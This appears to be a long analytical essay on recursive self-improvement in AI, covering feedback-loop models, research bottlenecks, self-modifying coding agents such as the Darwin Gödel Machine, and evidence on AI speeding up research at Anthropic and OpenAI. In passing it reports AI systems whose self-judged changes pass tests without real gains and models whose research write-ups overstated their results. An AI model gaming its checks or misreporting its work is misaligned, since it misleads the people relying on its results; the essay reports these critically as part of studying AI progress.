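Nearly all the papers were about what Chen, Wang and Qu call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests. They contrast it with open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement. The counts are approximate because the classification relied heavily on keywords in titles and abstracts. The distinction differs from Yudkowsky's, because a coding agent could become much better at improving itself while its tests stayed the same.

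Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed the evidence in 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 26 studies claimed that the improvement procedure had itself improved, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider the distinctively recursive claim. Of those 26, only four compared earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with the same budget. The other 22 may have had better procedures too, but a higher final score isn't enough to show it.

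Even the score can be misleading if the system chooses its changes with an unreliable judge. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a model that trained by judging its own answers. It accepted more and more of them, but its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, yet the robot never succeeded at the task the changes were meant for.

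### A test for announced cases

Four questions separate most of the things that people call RSI:

1. Does the change last after the current task ends?
2. Will the part that changed help make the next improvement?
3. Does the new version make larger improvements than the old one when both start from the same point with the same budget?
4. Which parts of the work would stop if the people left?

If the answer to question 1 is no, the system has only revised its output. If the answer to question 2 is no, it has improved without becoming better at improving. Question 3 is what Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test, which gives the most direct evidence of recursion. The answer to question 4 shows how autonomous the process is.

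Suppose a company announces that its coding agent, Quill, has achieved recursive self-improvement. Quill 1 solved 50% of a set of programming tasks. It then used $10,000 of compute to rewrite its own tools, producing Quill 2, which solves 62%. Engineers chose the tasks and approved the changes.

The new tools are permanent, and Quill 2 will use them the next time it edits its code, so the answers to questions 1 and 2 are yes. We can't answer question 3 from the announcement. To find out, a tester could give each version a fresh copy of Quill 1 to improve and $10,000 to spend, repeat this several times, and score the results on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes. If the copies improved by Quill 1 and Quill 2 both average 62%, Quill 2 is better at programming tasks but no better at improving agents. It is better at improving agents if its copies average 68% while Quill 1's average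 62%.

Quill 2 could pass this test and still fall short of Sunehag's definition. Suppose it spends another $10,000 on improving itself and gets only from 62% to 66%. Quill 1 gained 12 points for the same money, and Quill 2 has gained 4. It is the better improver, but the improvements that remain are harder to find, and the difficulty has grown faster than its skill. (The tester would also have to check that a point means the same at 62% as at 50%, since the unsolved tasks are probably the hardest.)

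On question 4, without the engineers nobody would choose the tasks or approve the changes. Quill would therefore count as RSI for Genewein and colleagues, but not for Anthropic or Toner. The company could fairly say that its agent had helped improve itself and had become better at doing so, but not that the agent no longer needed people or that the next improvement would be easier.

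## When would self-improvement accelerate, and when would it fade?

In the Quill example, the second version was better at making improvements but made less progress, because the remaining improvements were harder to find. The same could happen to Good's series of ever better machines. Suppose each machine is 20% better at research than the one before, but each improvement takes 30% more research to find. Every new machine then takes about 8% longer to design than the last, even with no people involved. In that case, the explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow wouldn't happen.

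Research in many fields gets harder over time. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares it to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research by the end of the period. AI research has used up some of its easy gains too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an idea that researchers can discover only once.

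### A model of the feedback loop

Whether progress speeds up depends on which grows faster, the difficulty of research or the ability to do it. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two using an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it is:

Ȧ = *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>φ</sup>

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how much it improves per year, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponents λ and φ are elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. φ, the direct elasticity, measures how past progress affects further progress when the number of researchers stays the same.

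For efficiency to keep growing by the same percentage, Ȧ has to double whenever *A* doubles. With a fixed staff, that happens only if φ is 1. If φ is 0.4, doubling *A* raises Ȧ by only 32%, so the next doubling takes 52% longer. Cunningham and colleagues report direct elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Those industries have kept growing steadily only by continually increasing their research effort.

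AI that helps with research adds a loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and the more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. To find the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of its steps. If 1% more efficiency makes a model 2% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up improvement by 0.25%, the loop has a strength of 0.5. They then add the direct elasticity:

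total elasticity = direct elasticity + (elasticity of capability to efficiency × elasticity of improvement to capability)

Without growth in outside inputs, a total below 1 means that as efficiency rises, growth slows and gradually fades. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If the elasticities never change, loops of different strengths have these effects:

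| Strength of loop | Total elasticity | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of tenth doubling | Time for first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 0.4 | 52% longer | 42 years | 122 years |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 1.9 years | 14 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 6 months | 7.5 years |

If the total elasticity is 1.1, successive doublings of efficiency take 1 year, 0.93 years, 0.87 years and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take just under 15 years, so efficiency would become infinite in that time unless the elasticity fell.

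Over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain in efficiency, crossing the threshold matters less than the infinity would imply. A loop of 0.5 is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but it still cuts the time from 122 years to 14. A loop of 0.7 is above the threshold, but it only cuts the time further to 7.5 years. A company near the threshold might not know for years which side it was on.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold and warns that a self-amplifying process can at first look like ordinary progress. But more spending on chips and researchers can speed up progress without strengthening the self-improvement loop, so a measured acceleration, such as the recent one in OpenAI's pretraining loss, isn't enough to show that the process sustains itself.

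Burtsev's threshold works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, the number of people each infected person infects. It measures how much further gain each gain in AI's research ability produces, after allowing for the rising difficulty of research. Two companies can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose each gets 0.7 units of further gain from every unit of its own progress, and 0.4 from every unit of the other's, through published papers or shared software. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.1.

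### What could weaken the loop

AI research needs more than intelligence, and a shortage of any other input, such as compute for experiments, could reduce what a more capable model adds. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for research, and each experiment occupies 1,000 of them for a week. It can run ten experiments a week whether it has a hundred AI researchers or a million. The extra researchers are useful only if they can choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones.

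Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers can substitute for compute. They measured this by the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and below 1 when it can't. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of compute wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

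But the leading models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require a direct elasticity above 1, and in that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. They find that fairly implausible.

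We can't tell from their data which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run never changed. When they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below the threshold.

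Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think there may be ways around the shortage. They point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and could keep doing so. How much this helps depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, every gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips. But if they have to test each idea in a run as large as the latest model's, better algorithms don't increase the number of runs the chips can handle. AI could still relieve the shortage by becoming better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

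Training compute may also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have made pretraining about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If new algorithms help mainly in ever larger runs, they will help a developer less once its compute stops growing. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were looking for them. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it.

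People are a bottleneck as long as AI can do only part of the research. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks instantly, and every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, the same human staff can complete at most ten times as many projects. In Tadepalli's model, extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others, and the ceiling is about 370 times with the paper's baseline figures. The ceiling rises further only if AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

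Tadepalli estimates how fast this is happening from METR's time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. Judging by the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The calculation depends on longer tasks being harder, but a research director may need only an hour to choose next year's main project, and an AI that can program for a week without help may still choose badly.

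Data could also run short. Some improvements to data work only once, such as filtering junk out of a collection of web pages. Practice problems for reinforcement learning are easier to keep producing, because AI can write them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 CSET workshop, describes an employee of a leading AI company who used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made himself. This example doesn't show whether generated environments teach a model as much as the same number of carefully made ones.

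Developers also have to tell good changes from bad ones. Burtsev's model includes the fraction of each potential gain that survives testing, review and installation in the next AI model. Suppose one unit of gain could produce 1.5 units of further gain, but 40% of that is lost because reviewers can't keep up or because the tests accept changes that don't help. The figure falls to 0.9, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Existing benchmarks don't measure this fraction for improvements in AI's research ability, so nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. It is fairly easy to check whether a program runs faster, but checking a new model architecture can require an expensive training run.

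Delay limits the speed of the loop even when resources are plentiful. A new AI model can help with research only after its developer has trained and tested it. If each development cycle takes six months and each gain produces a further gain 1.5 times as large, then in Burtsev's model the gains can't grow by more than a factor of 2.25 a year, however much research the company does in the meantime.

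The same limit would eventually affect the worked example. With a loop of 0.7, the 21st doubling of efficiency would begin after about 11 years and take three months. Training a leading model from scratch also takes months, so the doublings could hardly keep getting shorter unless training runs did too. Eth and Davidson think training runs could get shorter, because a more efficient algorithm can reach the same capability in less time.

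### Why an acceleration might not last

Self-improvement can accelerate and then soon fade, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it a thousand times cheaper cuts the total by just under 50%, so the further hundredfold improvement saves less than 5% of the original cost. Some steps also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast.

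An experiment METR published in July 2026 shows a similar pattern on a small scale. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Returns on human work fell much more slowly, and METR estimates that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence about AI research in general.

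Burtsev shows mathematically that a loop must fall below the threshold if research gets harder without limit as a method approaches its ceiling, while AI's help stays bounded. A new method could raise the ceiling and start another acceleration. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect growth in a finite system to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then levelling off, but nobody knows how far AI research will get before it slows. If it levels off after two doublings of efficiency, the acceleration will be a minor event in the history of computing, whereas twenty doublings would increase efficiency about a millionfold.

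### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's strength from published figures. They rewrote their condition as the product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has too, because both staff and computing capacity have grown at about that rate. That makes the return about 1.

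They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort, which would then triple efficiency again. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

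The actual gain seems to have been smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while an average of 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

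Even 9% may be too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The fourfold figure also covers only the work people do, which is just part of what research needs, so total research effort must have risen by less. The survey appeared with the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one that supplies the 16 points. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

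The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The frontier-scale estimate for pretraining, 2.5-fold a year, would raise the threshold to about 18%, and faster growth in research effort would also raise it. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for determining which side of the threshold AI is on.

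Tadepalli instead separates two effects of better AI, which can take over more research tasks and do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both. If AI only does more work per chip, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest of the research. If it only takes over more tasks, the developer has to divide the same chips among more of them.

In Tadepalli's baseline estimate, each doubling of research effort doubles the ceiling set by human tasks 3.45 times and AI's work per unit of compute 1.07 times. Both numbers must exceed 1 for self-improvement to accelerate. The 1.07 figure has a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52 and comes from comparing two rough growth rates. AI's work per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold.

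Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs cover a range of published estimates and the data is too poor for a precise forecast. The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

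### Explosion or plateau?

Eth and Davidson's case for an explosion starts with AI that can do all AI research without people. In the simplest model, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. An explosion follows if the return to research, the only quantity left to estimate, exceeds 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional test, which compares how fast algorithms have historically improved with how fast research inputs have grown.

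On that test, an explosion looks plausible. Eth and Davidson put the return between 1 and 4. Tadepalli lists other central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. In the worked example, loops of 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to returns of 0.83 and 1.17, so the published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. These estimates come from a period when people did nearly all the research and their compute for experiments grew each year. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might get a much lower return.

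Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion either, because diminishing returns can coexist with a return above 1. In his own figures for computer chips, research increased 18-fold over 43 years, or about four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. The return was therefore about 5, even though research productivity fell sharply. Progress in chips didn't explode because doubling a chip's capacity never doubled the number of chip designers. AI is different to the extent that it can replace researchers and not just give them better tools.

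In a broader version of the argument, more capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and it could speed up research on the chips themselves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these feedback loops in one economic model. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. The argument depends heavily on this condition, and people who expect a plateau predict that automation will be slow.

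Self-improvement could also fade because economic growth may be too slow to pay for ever more research, as Cunningham and colleagues note. They add that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Trammell and Korinek review the economics of AI that could do nearly all work. They conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy, but might not cause it unless production is also automated.

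Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, mainly because it requires rapid growth to continue through many doublings. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one well-known model from that period predicted that it would be infinite by 2026. But forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad thinks that predicting such extraordinary growth in intelligence requires correspondingly strong evidence, and that a few years of acceleration aren't enough.

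This is a good objection to confident predictions of an explosion, but a weaker reason to expect little change. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it increases a thousandfold in three years even without acceleration. A brief acceleration on top of that could still outpace the people responsible for testing new models. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the size of an explosion as a separate question from whether one happens. Their answer depends on how much automation initially speeds up research and how far software is from its limits.

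The experts at CSET's workshop, who came from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits, divided along similar lines. Toner and colleagues report that most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier. The experts broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one.

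More data may not make the two groups agree, because they make different assumptions about how AI research works. If a company announced that AI had written all its code for a year, the first group could take this as a sign that the rest of the research would soon follow. The second could reply that writing code was the easy part, and that experiments or people's judgement about what to try would now limit progress.

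To test one of these assumptions directly, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

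## How much is AI already improving AI?

The best-documented cases of AI improving AI come from small research systems, whose designers can record every change and test its effect. AI companies report much larger effects, but people, chips and AI all contribute to each new model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to AI.

### Systems that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps versions that still work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple agent made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Their system then repeated four steps:

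1. A selection program picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the original. It favours agents that have high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

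After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks the system tried from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had written itself a more precise editing tool and had started making several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best one.

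The score on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search rose from 14% to 38%. This 24-point gain exceeds the 16.5-point gain on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of it probably came from selecting agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks. Passing SWE-bench's tests also doesn't guarantee good software, since METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes by recent AI agents.

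Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the system had become better at improving agents. In one comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, however good its descendants became. Progress was fast at first but soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is close to a swap test, but it compares two whole runs rather than single improvements from the same starting point. In another comparison, the system had no archive and always built on its latest version, so one bad change made all the later ones harder. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents.

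People chose the system's tasks and wrote its rules for selecting agents, and the language model's parameters never changed. When the researchers replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's score rose to 59.5%, while the original agent scored 19% with the same model. The improvements therefore weren't specific to one model, but the better model came from Anthropic's ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training program, which they left out because training a model takes so much compute. Even without that training, one run took about two weeks.

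The design also assumes that an agent with a higher programming score is better at modifying itself. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relaxes this assumption by evaluating an agent together with its descendants, a group called its "clade" (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). A mediocre agent with excellent descendants can therefore be a better starting point than a strong agent with poor ones. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents can also edit the modification procedure, which people usually fix in advance (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). These systems still change the software around a model that a company has trained separately.

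### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves other programs instead of its own code. A user describes a problem and supplies a starting program, usually a poor one, and an evaluator that scores any replacement. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model changes some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator scores the new programs, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best ones in later rounds. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it also tries to keep the programs varied, for instance in length and complexity. Otherwise the search could fill up with near-copies of one good program.

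Some of these programs help to run or train AI. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the scheduling program recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A faster matrix routine cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve uses.

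This is a real but weak feedback loop. The matrix routine became 23% faster, but it seems to have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than about 5%. To keep reducing training time, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts of the process.

AlphaEvolve needs a reliable evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months adjusting their instructions and scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions, because they noticed many requirements only when a program violated them. Scoring the speed of a matrix routine is comparatively easy, but nobody has a similar formula for whether a research question is worth asking.

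### What companies report

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on AI's role in building AI. The code figures in the table come from an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The research share comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September.

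| Measure | Figure | How Anthropic obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% in September 2026 | Count of the company's code |
| Code contributed per engineer per day | Over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter of 2026 | Count of the company's code |
| AI research and development led by Claude, under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Estimate using ratings by Anthropic's own models |
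| Staff productivity with Claude | About 4 times | Survey of staff |

Engineers can write only a tenth of the code and still be much less than ten times as productive as before. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, and Claude adds 900 lines of charts, extra tests and single-use tools. Claude now writes 90% of her code, but if she would not have written most of those lines herself, the only gain is the work they save her or what she learns from them.

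Research also involves much more than code, so an increase in code doesn't by itself show an equal increase in research. Anthropic reported earlier that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to METR's summary, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done, though he gives no upper limit.

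The 26% figure is at least an attempt to measure research itself. But it relies on Claude models to judge how much Claude contributed, and they could share a bias in Claude's favour or misunderstand who had the important idea. The percentage also depends on how projects are weighted. If Claude leads 26 small software projects and people lead 74 projects that include the design of the next model, Claude leads 26% of the projects but may account for far less of the progress. The rise from under 1% in six months is probably more informative than the level, since a constant bias would affect both figures.

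Staff surveys have different problems. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its own earlier research showing that such questions are hard to answer accurately. METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this on other evidence.

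Even a perfectly accurate survey of employee productivity would not show how much faster Anthropic's models improve. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that overall progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. It puts the equivalent figure in another forecasting model at around eight times, and Anthropic's own estimate implies something like 40 times. A fourfold gain in productivity could therefore mean that AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress or barely changed it.

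### An outside estimate of the speed-up

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, employees and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

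Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

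METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace and would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out a similar gap between the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible.

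In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster in late 2025 because the company adopted a kind of training OpenAI already used. OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024. They started improving about twice as fast around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI systems doing research, because coding agents weren't good enough yet. If AI research assistance had since produced a further doubling, the leading models across the industry should have sped up twice, and they don't seem to have.

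This is a good explanation of how the acceleration began, and METR also thinks that causes other than AI influenced progress in late 2025. It is less clear whether it explains the pace a year later, when Anthropic was using Claude much more for research. Public scores can't separate the two causes, because a new training method and better research assistance can both make scores rise faster. The choice of benchmark also matters. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, but the fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no change. WeirdML V2 allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for those conditions.

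### Can AI do the research itself?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace researchers rather than just speed them up. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and let each spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, the models' methods would have raised it to 53 and 50.4.

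Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. This is a serious weakness in a researcher, because a company that relied on the write-ups might build the next experiment on a method that doesn't work. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task. But they had already learned of the human method from their training data, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

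*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions with no single correct answer. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and they did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the work and rejected both results.

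Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have spent months on their own answer may grade harshly. Still, expert graders can notice a badly chosen experiment or an unjustified conclusion, which an automatic score would miss. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises most existing tests of AI research ability for covering only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

AI has progressed very fast on such tasks. Anthropic reports that on a test of reproducing research results, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to more or less solving the whole test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result requires getting code to run and arriving at a known answer. Epoch AI's task also had a clear score, but it required the models to come up with their own method, and they did badly, so ease of checking isn't the whole explanation.

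The agents in these studies are no longer the newest, so their results should not be treated as a ceiling. As the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) states, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and METR adds that they are getting harder to measure. But the newest models also have limits. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (*Our latest work*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

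### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

A company's training results might reveal an acceleration that tests of individual agents miss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI had measured how well each model predicted the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

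If these losses are in natural logarithms per token, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 40%, and 0.76 to about 47%. Gains of this size can matter because the model makes such predictions across an enormous range of text, and getting the hard ones right can require understanding what a program does.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute than the last, so progress should slow down if compute grows steadily.

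The timing fits the idea that AI has started to speed up AI research, but recent progress also stands out partly because so little came before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through reinforcement learning and other post-training.

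gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, therefore suggests that OpenAI simply fixed a problem. By this account, the company had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. When it solved this in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use chips that it hadn't been able to exploit before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about that time as the result of two years of research coming together.

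The published figures make it plausible that the apparent acceleration was a long pause followed by catching up, which would produce much the same graph. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the autumn of 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, an average of roughly 0.04 a year. That is about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 happened within about a year, so OpenAI had managed at least half the 2026 pace long before AI could do much research.

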